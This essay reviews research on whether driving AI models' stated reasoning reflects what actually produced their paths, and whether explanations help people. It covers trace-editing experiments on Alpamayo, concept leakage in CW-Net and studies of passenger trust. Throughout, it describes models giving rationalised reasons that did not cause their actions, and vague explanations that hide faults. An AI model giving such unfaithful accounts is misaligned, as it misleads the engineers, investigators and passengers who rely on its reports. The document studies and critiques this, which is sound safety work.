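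Arias and colleagues let programmers hide parts of a tree and translate the rest into English. Choosing what to hide takes judgement. At the green light, a designer might drop the line about the exception without losing anything, but also dropping p1 would leave the passenger with "I waited because I could not go". The car should keep the full tree even when it shows a short answer, so that an investigator can check the answer against the tree.

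## Whether a learned driver's stated reasons are its real ones

A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces a driving path and a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian on the crossing", but the output doesn't show whether the sentence influenced the path. Unlike a rule-based program, the model has no justification tree to check its explanations against.

### How Alpamayo produces words and a path

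Much of the research on this question uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose weights are public. NVIDIA describes the design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025):

1. An encoder turns images from several cameras into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion becomes tokens too.
2. Cosmos-Reason, a model that handles both images and language, takes in these tokens and writes a reasoning trace.
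3. A separate network, the "action expert", starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second.
4. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

A typical trace is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Each training example NVIDIA built names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a fixed list that excludes vague advice such as "be cautious". It gives only causes that were visible before the decision.

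NVIDIA claims that the traces make the model easier to interpret and could support safety checks while the car drives. It argues that the stated decisions should "directly condition" the path. On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised the consistency between reasoning and action by 37%.

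But the action expert could also work out a path from the images without using the trace. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it draws on everything Cosmos-Reason has stored, which includes the images and the car's motion as well as the trace. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of 130 methods, NVIDIA's own researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues call rationalisation the core risk of traces that describe a scene.

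### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. NVIDIA's 12% gain is evidence only that the reasoning is functional. Foutter and colleagues also compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the reasoning trace stayed the same or got worse.

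They define faithfulness by what happens when someone interferes with the reasoning. In their model, an observation o leads to a scene description z₁, then a justification z₂, a decision z₃ and finally a path a. Each step depends only on the one before it. If an experimenter overwrites the decision with z′, a faithful model must satisfy

p(a | do(z₃ = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

where p is a probability and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. The path must depend on the new decision alone. If "keep lane" becomes "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, with no other route by which the images could restore the original plan.

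Alpamayo can't literally meet a requirement that its words alone determine how it drives, because its action expert also has access to the images. Probably no car should meet it, since the words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb. A more reasonable requirement is that the words determine the decision and the images supply the details.

A trace could also be faithful without causing anything. A BDI agent's log can accurately record decisions it didn't cause, and a trace might do the same for a decision made elsewhere in the network. Editing the trace's words tests whether they affect the path, but to test whether they are accurate, researchers have to change the thing mentioned in the trace and see whether the path changes.

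### Editing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did both. The team, at KAIST in South Korea, tested Alpamayo-R1, its successor Alpamayo-1.5, and two other VLA models, AutoVLA and ORION. They let each model write its trace, replaced the text, and had the model compute a new path from the same images. They made five kinds of edit:

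- **Delete:** remove the text.
- **Filler:** replace it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- **Swap:** insert the decision from another scene.
- **Mistake:** have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left".
- **Negate:** contradict the decision with a fixed template.

Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. They measured the average distance between the new path and the original, then subtracted the distance that the paraphrase caused. For scale, they blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved the path. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from their published averages:

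| Model and test scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's dataset | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's dataset | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's dataset | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION respond mainly to whether reasoning text is present, and much less to what it means. Changing the decision stated in ORION's text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text moved its path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved the path no further than rewording it.

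Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. That is fair for AutoVLA and ORION, but comparing the effect of edited reasoning with that of blank cameras is a harsh test for Alpamayo-1.5. A car with blank cameras can't see the road, whereas changing a nudge to the right into a nudge to the left should move the path by only a metre or two. The "mistake" edits moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. It would be more useful to know whether the path moved in the direction the new words called for, which a distance can't show.

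In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found some evidence that the text of a model's reasoning influences its speed in the expected direction. They inserted hand-written reasoning traces into Alpamayo-1.5 as it drove along an empty road in a simulator. A trace about a car in the way reduced the distance travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20 metres, and one about a pedestrian reduced it by 15. Text calling for acceleration slightly lengthened the planned path. But NVIDIA trained the model on real footage, and the unfamiliar simulated images probably weakened its vision, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

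ORION failed the same kind of test. One of its own traces made it plan a shorter path, but so did the same words in random order, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

### An experiment that found no influence

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light at an open junction, they replaced the model's reasoning trace with five others, describing a pedestrian approaching, an emergency stop for a red light, rapid acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The five resulting paths overlapped, even when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history. The paths should have diverged if the trace mattered, so the researchers concluded that the part of the model that produces the path never uses it.

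The disagreement has several possible explanations. Manalu and colleagues ran Alpamayo-1.5 on 349 real driving events, three times each, and measured small average differences. Chembu and colleagues judged plotted curves by eye, and they could easily have missed a shift of 0.64 metres, the largest average effect that the KAIST team found for Alpamayo-1.5, on a path that may be tens of metres long. The text may also have had little influence in their scene, because Nguyen and colleagues found that its influence varies with how obvious something is in the images. Chembu and colleagues took their images from nuScenes, a public dataset, whereas the KAIST team used NVIDIA's own data in the format that Alpamayo expects.

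A null result can also mean that the inserted text didn't reach the action expert properly. That is a real possibility here, since the five traces made no difference even when the model had no other information. The positive results from KAIST and Uber can't have this problem, because text that doesn't reach the action expert can't change the path. The KAIST experiment is therefore better evidence, and "never" is too strong a conclusion to draw from one scene.

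In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual situations such as road closures and accidents. When they increased the randomness of the model's writing until its reasoning traces were nonsense, its paths remained largely sensible. When they hid the traces from the action expert, Alpamayo 1.5's average score on a 10-point driving scale rose from 4.69 to 4.81 and Alpamayo 2's from 5.06 to 5.10, changes about the size of the variation between runs.

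These results fit the KAIST findings better than they first appear to. An ordinary trace mostly repeats what is already in the images, so the model loses little when the trace is removed or replaced with nonsense. A coherent but false trace adds information that contradicts the images, and this can divert the path. Removing the trace therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores it from one that uses it but can get the same information from the images.

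The KITScenes result counts against the idea that writing a trace helps Alpamayo drive. NVIDIA's 12% gain may still be real, because it came from comparing different trained models, and learning from explanations during training could improve a model even if writing them while driving does not.

### Erasing the object that the trace mentions

To test whether traces are accurate reports, Manalu and colleagues erased objects that the models had named as reasons for their actions, along with the objects' shadows and reflections, from the camera images. Each model then produced a new trace and path. The test covered 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

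The new traces did not mention the erased objects as if they were still there, so the text depends on the images and is not just a stock phrase. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, erasing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same. The truck was apparently not necessary for the original path, so citing it as the reason looks like a rationalisation. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this problem but no rate, so its frequency is unclear.

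If erasing the cited object doesn't change the path, the stated reason may still be real, because a second object may be enough to justify the same action, like the second pedestrian in the green-light example. A careful test would have to erase every object that could justify the action, first separately and then together.

### When the words and the path agree

It is much easier to check whether a model does what its trace describes. Manalu and colleagues took unedited outputs that mentioned a move to the left or right and looked at which side the path ended on:

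| Model and test scenes | Path matched the stated side |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's dataset | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's dataset | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) |

Alpamayo's 46% is no better than a coin toss, but the end of a path is a crude measure of a small manoeuvre. A car that nudges left within its lane on a road that bends right will still end up to the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) point out in *Drive the Thoughts* that a curve can look like a lane change unless one compares the path with the lane. They examined 100 traces from Alpamayo 1.5 that human annotators had judged to be sound, and found that the path carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74. Their sample included braking and following other cars, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but 46% probably understates how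 often Alpamayo carries out the manoeuvre it states.

Wagner and colleagues report a still lower figure. The path matched every stated action in only 16% of scenarios for Alpamayo 1.5 and 14% for Alpamayo 2. This is a strict standard, because they compared four steering and acceleration actions in each scenario and all four had to match. Individually, 61% of the actions matched for Alpamayo 1.5 and 56% for Alpamayo 2.

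AutoVLA looks far better on this test, yet replacing its stated decision with another barely changes its path. One explanation is that the images and driving instruction it receives produce both the words and the path. In OneVL, another driving model, the text can't influence the path, because the model computes its path from internal values that nobody can read and a separate component writes the text. Yet OneVL had the highest rate of full agreement, 39%, among the four driving-specific models that Wagner and colleagues tested.

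Foutter and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if the car's path really does come from it, and prove that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the path, assuming that someone can judge consistency perfectly. A consistent explanation can still be unfaithful, because something else could produce both the words and the path. For example, when the car in the first section slows for the brake lights in front but gives a pedestrian at the kerb as its reason, the reason is false even though it fits the path perfectly.

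### Training models to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness by training a critic model, Pinocchio. It checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the decision follows from the justification, and whether the path fits both the decision and the justification. They trained it on labels from Google's Gemini model, after finding that Gemini's labels matched the majority label from human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the question. They then used Pinocchio's outputs as a reward when training a driving model.

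The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, where the model had not trained. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path:

| Reward used in training | Consistent outputs | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate path only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by a general model | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's verdict | 61.4% | 4.32 |

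The improvement over training on the path alone is large, and the path became only about 4% less accurate. But Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also scored the final outputs, so the model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. Foutter and colleagues also prove that more consistent outputs are not necessarily more faithful.

They also used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model responded appropriately in both words and path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is roughly five scenes against three, too few to establish an improvement.

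Rewarding consistency might also narrow the explanations a model gives. Chembu and colleagues asked models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if something changed. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family Alpamayo is built on, answered 71%. They suspect that Alpamayo's consistency reward taught it to give only explanations that suit ordinary driving, but they didn't test this by retraining the model without the reward. They also marked answers as wrong if their software couldn't read them, which may have lowered Alpamayo's score.

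### Making the path follow the words

A designer can prevent a learned driver from bypassing its stated reasoning when it chooses a path. Wagner and colleagues discarded each model's path, extracted the stated actions from its trace (for example, to slow down and steer slightly left), and used a simple motion model to carry them out, so the stated actions determined the path. CW-Net uses a similar idea, routing a learned planner's decisions through named concepts.

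Driving scores improved for eight of the ten models, by as much as 1.34 points out of 10. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models often write a better plan than they carry out. Scores fell by 0.39 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.37 for Alpamayo 2, the best planners in the test. Developers of the strongest models would have to accept somewhat worse driving in return for this guarantee, at least with such a simple motion model.

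They would also get only half of what a passenger wants, because the stated decision would be real but the stated reason could be a rationalisation. If the trace is "slow down because of the pedestrian", the motion model uses only "slow down", which the language model might have produced because of the brake lights in front. To prevent that, the car would have to derive the decision from the stated reason, as the green-light program in the previous section derives "wait" from someone being on the crossing.

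### Checking traces with logic

Several teams have tried to check the reasons with logical conditions instead. Yu and colleagues treat each trace as a specification for the path that comes with it. Before relying on a trace, they require

reliable = grounded ∧ safe ∧ coherent

A reasoning trace is grounded if the images support its claims, safe if the proposed manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone, and coherent if the reasons plausibly justify the manoeuvre. Human annotators applied these tests to 150 traces from Alpamayo 1.5, and 100 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made claims that the images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead. Of the 75 traces about keeping in lane, 61 passed, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

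Yu and colleagues then checked whether the path matched the manoeuvre in each of the 100 reliable traces. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning that a path may be unsafe, whatever the model's real reasons were.

They also built monitors to detect mismatches automatically. The best one describes the path relative to the lanes on a map and uses a language model to check whether it matches the words. Depending on the language model, it scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on a measure that penalizes both missed mismatches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. False alarms were common. The monitor is far from a formal proof, because a language model makes the final judgement and people had to do the reliability checks by hand.

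Other checks use more explicit rules. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Yang's team in which a program compares structured parts of the trace with the model's final decision and rewards agreement, but only during training. Liu and colleagues' system combines data from several sensors into one list of objects and requires a language model to tie its factual claims to items on that list. The system checks each draft against the list and revises it if necessary. In tests that involved answering questions about a scene rather than driving through it, the model mentioned fewer objects that weren't there.

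Even a perfect version of these checks would accept the explanation that the car slowed for the pedestrian at the kerb, because the pedestrian is there and the car does slow down. Someone has to run the model again with the pedestrian erased to find out that the brake lights were the real cause. An investigator could do that after a crash if the developer had kept the camera images and the exact version of the model.

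## Whether explanations help people, and when they are owed

Passengers can't rerun a model to test its stated reasons, and neither can a safety driver with a second or two to react. This raises the questions of whether the explanation helps them and whether the developer has a duty to provide it.

Safety drivers have to predict what an autonomous vehicle will do, engineers have to correct it, passengers have to decide whether to trust it, and courts may have to hold its maker to account. Because the vehicle can kill and explanations let people do these things, the argument goes, developers owe them explanations. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) argues similarly that because automated vehicles make high-stakes decisions that affect passengers, people should expect the vehicles to justify those decisions by naming their causes in terms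 the listener can understand.

The middle step, that explanations let people do these things, is a testable claim about human behaviour. Until recently, researchers had tested it mostly in simulators.

### Named concepts between the scene and the path

In September 2026 a team from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a test on a real car in *Nature*. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network or CW-Net, fits inside an existing learned planner. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes the design, which works roughly like this:

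1. The planner's network condenses the scene around the car into internal numbers.
2. A classifier turns those numbers into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner uses the concept scores to rate possible paths, and the car follows the best one.
4. A display shows the active concepts to the person in the car.

The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled driving scenes and designed CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports a difference in driving ability of less than 1% in benchmarks against leading planners. Tomov, a Motional engineer and a senior author of the CW-Net paper, calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the last part of the planner acts only on the concepts. A vision-language-action model, by contrast, can write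 a sentence and then choose a path without using it.

A preprint of the paper describes three events on a test track. In one, the car stopped near parked cars. The other two are more revealing because the safety driver's theory about the car's behaviour was wrong.

In one case, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers took the cone away, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead that didn't exist.

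In the other case, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, so the driver assumed the planner was taking the cyclist into account. CW-Net's display indicated that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a backup braking system had stopped the car. The driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and later analysis showed the caution was justified.

The cyclist case is the best evidence in this literature that explanations help people. The driver had correctly predicted every time that the car would stop, so watching it for longer would only have made the driver more confident. The driver learned from the explanation that only one backup kept the car from hitting the cyclist.

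The incident also shows a limit of the design. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but here the backup system braked and no concept was involved. An experienced safety driver noticed that a label was missing, but a passenger might not. The two accounts differ about the fault. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist and the planner ignored the detection. An engineer would need to know which account is right, because the repairs are different.

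A handful of events with a safety driver can't show how often explanations help, so the preprint also reports an online study in which 120 people rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken view. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. Rejecting a mistaken view doesn't necessarily mean making better predictions, but MIT News reports that explanations also significantly improved predictions in online studies that used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads.

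### Whether the concept scores match their names

According to the preprint, the concept classifier had a precision of 23%, so less than a quarter of the concepts it reported were actually present.

Low precision is less damning than it sounds, because most concepts are rare. Suppose there is a cyclist nearby in 100 of 10,000 scenes. A classifier that detects 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 3% of the other scenes will report a cyclist in 387 scenes and be wrong about 297 of them. Its precision is 23%, even though it is right about 97% of all scenes. But someone watching the display sees only the reports, most of which are wrong.

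An explanation can be faithful to what caused the car's behavior and still be false about the road, so false reports don't refute the claim that the explanations are causally faithful. In the cone event, the explanation was useful because its report was false.

A more serious worry is that the score may not measure what its name suggests. CW-Net has to both match the concept labels and copy the original planner. Suppose the original planner slows for cones, but "cone" is not one of the named concepts. The classifier could learn to give "close to cyclist" a score of 0.4 near a cone, 0.9 near a cyclist and 0.1 otherwise, and the last part of the planner could learn to slow down a little at 0.4. The score would then cause the car to slow, but its name would mislead everyone who saw it.

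Researchers call this concept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which is more sympathetic to leakage than most work on it, gives a definition (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) for leakage about the final decision:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is whether the concept is really present, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the decision, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The score leaks if it reveals more about the decision than the concept does.

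Good driving is no evidence against leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't hurt performance. A planner that loses less than 1% of its performance when all its decisions have to pass through named concepts may have a very good list of concepts, or it may be leaking.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether image classifiers pass information through their concept layer that the concept names don't describe. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carry no information about their images, and then retrain the model. If it still gives the right final answers, information must be leaking through the concept layer regardless of the names. One of the models they tested, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final stage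 could extract extra information from graded concept scores. CW-Net could have the same problem if its planner uses graded scores too. A simple check would be to round every score to 0 or 1 and see whether the car drives worse. Neither Tomov nor MIT News mentions a test of this kind.

A low leakage score is not enough to show that a model's concepts explain its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of concept model using two measures, one for what a concept's score reveals about the final answer and one for what it reveals about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) sets out scores of both kinds. On the first measure, the standard design scored 0.0523 and a model called ECBM scored only 0.0017. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which makes the concepts useless as an explanation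 of the answer. CW-Net avoids that failure if the last part of its planner has no input other than its concepts.

Removing leakage can also make a model perform much worse if its concepts don't cover everything that matters, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes. Most people would rather have a car that slows for cones it has no concept for than one that drives through them. A sensible compromise would be to give the planner an extra channel labelled "other reason", so that the display at least shows when something besides the named concepts influenced a decision.

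The scores can fairly be called "causally faithful", but it has not been shown that the words can. The results on prediction still hold, because a safety driver can benefit from a label that is only roughly right. A court deciding whether the planner responded to a cyclist would need the words to be causally faithful too.

### Explanations that reassure without helping

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people take control from the driving software. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), which describes a simulator dataset, summarises a study of 64 people in Level 3 driving, where the software drives but a person must take over when asked. Some had a basic display and others had one that explained what was happening. The explanations did not make people take over significantly faster, whether or not the takeover was planned, but they did make the takeover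 smoother, with 58% less deviation in steering angle. *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, reports preliminary results from a simulator study of attacks on the driving software. The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the type of attack.

Trust rose far more than performance did. People with the explanatory display trusted the system more before, during and after the takeover, by more than 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect. This increase in every phase doesn't fit well with the description's suggestion that explanations may work by "calibrating appropriate trust", because calibrated trust goes down when the system is about to fail. The extra trust may have been deserved, but the increase alone can't establish that.

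People also expect explanations to reassure them. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed that their trust in a self-driving car would improve significantly if it could explain its actions, and 21 felt uneasy when they couldn't understand what such a car was doing. This is evidence that people want explanations, but not that the resulting trust would be justified, since an empty explanation can also reassure. In a later study, Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

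The later study, *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), shows how vague explanations can hide faults. In it, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign", that concealed any mistakes by its perception software. On the other two, it gave specific explanations that exposed the mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove safely on all three rides.

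Passengers' average anxiety, on a seven-point scale, was 2.81 with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific and mostly correct ones, and 3.93 with specific ones when half were wrong. The abstract suggests that passengers felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones when errors were few, but the averages for perceived safety, 4.93 and 4.89, did not differ significantly. Specific explanations therefore brought no clear benefit when the car's perception was good and made passengers much more anxious when it was bad, so a company that only wanted calm passengers would choose vague ones.

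Omeiza and colleagues chose errors that had no effect on the driving, and they treat the passengers' anxiety as a possible downside of transparency. But repeated misclassification contributed to the Tempe crash, so a passenger whose car misidentifies every second road user is right to be nervous. She can't do anything about the errors, though, whereas an engineer with the same information could.

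Wrong explanations also change what people think of the driving itself. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation. The car drove correctly in all three. When it braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanation was accurate, wrong about the reason ("a cyclist is crossing"), or wrong about the action as well ("merging right").

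| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues found the drop in confidence surprising, since the driving never changed. Whether participants were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. If it faithfully reflects what the car perceived, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian has misperceived the road, and people should trust its driving less. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the error is not evidence about the driving. The participants could not tell which was the case. The study also had no version without explanations, so it shows that bad explanations do harm but not that good ones help.

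Explanations help some people with some tasks. The evidence that they help is good for a safety driver who needs to predict what a flawed planner will do, but weak for a passenger who has no controls. Increasing trust is a poor reason to demand explanations, because trust is easy to increase without improving anything else.

### If the car has a safe record

Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have spared at least 841 people an injury. Someone who accepts that figure may not see why a car that crashes much less often than human drivers should also have to explain what it does, since people take lifts every day without asking why they stopped.

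A good safety record is a good reason not to make every car give its passengers a commentary. It is a much weaker reason to deny explanations to engineers and investigators, because a record is an average over many trips and can't show whether a particular stop was a fault. If a car stops for a cyclist only because its backup works, its record stays spotless until the backup fails. A new company has no record yet, and an established company's record may not apply after it changes its software. Someone injured by a car is also owed an explanation of that crash, however many others the fleet has avoided.

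### If human drivers can't explain themselves either

A driver who pulled out in front of a motorcycle may sincerely report that she judged the gap to be safe, when she never saw the motorcycle. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

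The diagnosis has some psychological support. Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. On this view, a driving model whose reasoning trace is a rationalisation is no worse than a human driver who rationalises a decision afterwards.

Hill accepts the first premise, that human decisions are opaque, but rejects the second. The hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and much the same from one person to the next, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals, and change quickly. Hill's main examples are discrimination and the destruction of humanity, but the point also applies to driving. Human drivers fail for familiar reasons, such as being drunk, tired or on the phone, and the law has had a century to adapt to them. Autonomous vehicles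 can fail in ways that sober drivers don't, such as repeatedly braking for a vehicle that isn't there.

The reply is less convincing for a single fleet. Thousands of cars with the same software are more alike than any thousand human drivers, so what engineers learn from one applies to the rest. But that similarity lasts only until the next software release, and it also means every car shares any fault.

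The same standard applies to drivers and developers: each should give the best account they reasonably can. Courts don't simply take a driver's word for what happened, which is why the operator's phone records mattered in Tempe. A developer can give a better account than a driver because a model's decision can be rerun and a person's can't, so expecting more from developers isn't a double standard.

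Zerilli and colleagues' argument still rules out some demands. Nobody requires a complete account of a human driver's brain, so it would be unreasonable to keep a safer car off the road until someone can account for every number in its network. The argument also rules out demanding explanations that make the car drive worse, since explainability would be of little benefit to a person the car hit. Forcing Alpamayo's path to follow its stated actions, for example, lowered its driving score.

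### If everyone needs a different account

The word "explanation" may be too vague to base a duty on, because different people want different things from one. An engineer investigating the phantom vehicle wants the concept scores for every tenth of a second. A court wants evidence that neither side could have altered. A passenger wants a single sentence, or no message at all. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when cars should speak, asks its participants whether a message interrupted what they were doing and in which situations the car should stay silent.

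Doctors owe explanations to patients, colleagues and courts. These explanations can differ, but they must all be consistent with the same facts. For a car, that means keeping one full record from which each explanation can be drawn. Developers' clearest duty is to provide this record, since engineers and investigators can act on it and only developers can make sure it exists. Disclosure law then determines who gets to see it.

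Safety drivers, and owners who may have to take over, are owed explanations that help them predict what the car will do. Developers should have to test whether their explanations improve those predictions, and asking people whether they feel more trust does not test this.

Robotaxi passengers have a weaker claim to be told why the car braked, but a strong claim not to be misled about it. In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) warns about talking assistants that appear to be the car but have no connection to the driving system. Such an assistant can only guess why the car acted, as another passenger might, but it has the authority of the car's own voice. Hardin doubts that separating the two roles is enough, because in one experiment, giving the driving and entertainment systems separate voices made no significant difference to trust.

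Connecting the assistant to the planner would give it access to the real reasons for the car's actions, but letting it also influence the planner would create a new danger. A passenger's complaint that the car is too careful might lead the car to cut off other traffic. A one-way link would avoid this by letting the assistant read the planner's record but not change the driving.

Waymo has kept its in-car assistant, Gemini, separate from the system that drives the car. The assistant can pass on a request to pull over, but it has no other control over the car's movement and no access to real-time driving data (Waymo, 2026). If a passenger asks why the car has just braked, it can honestly answer only that it doesn't know.
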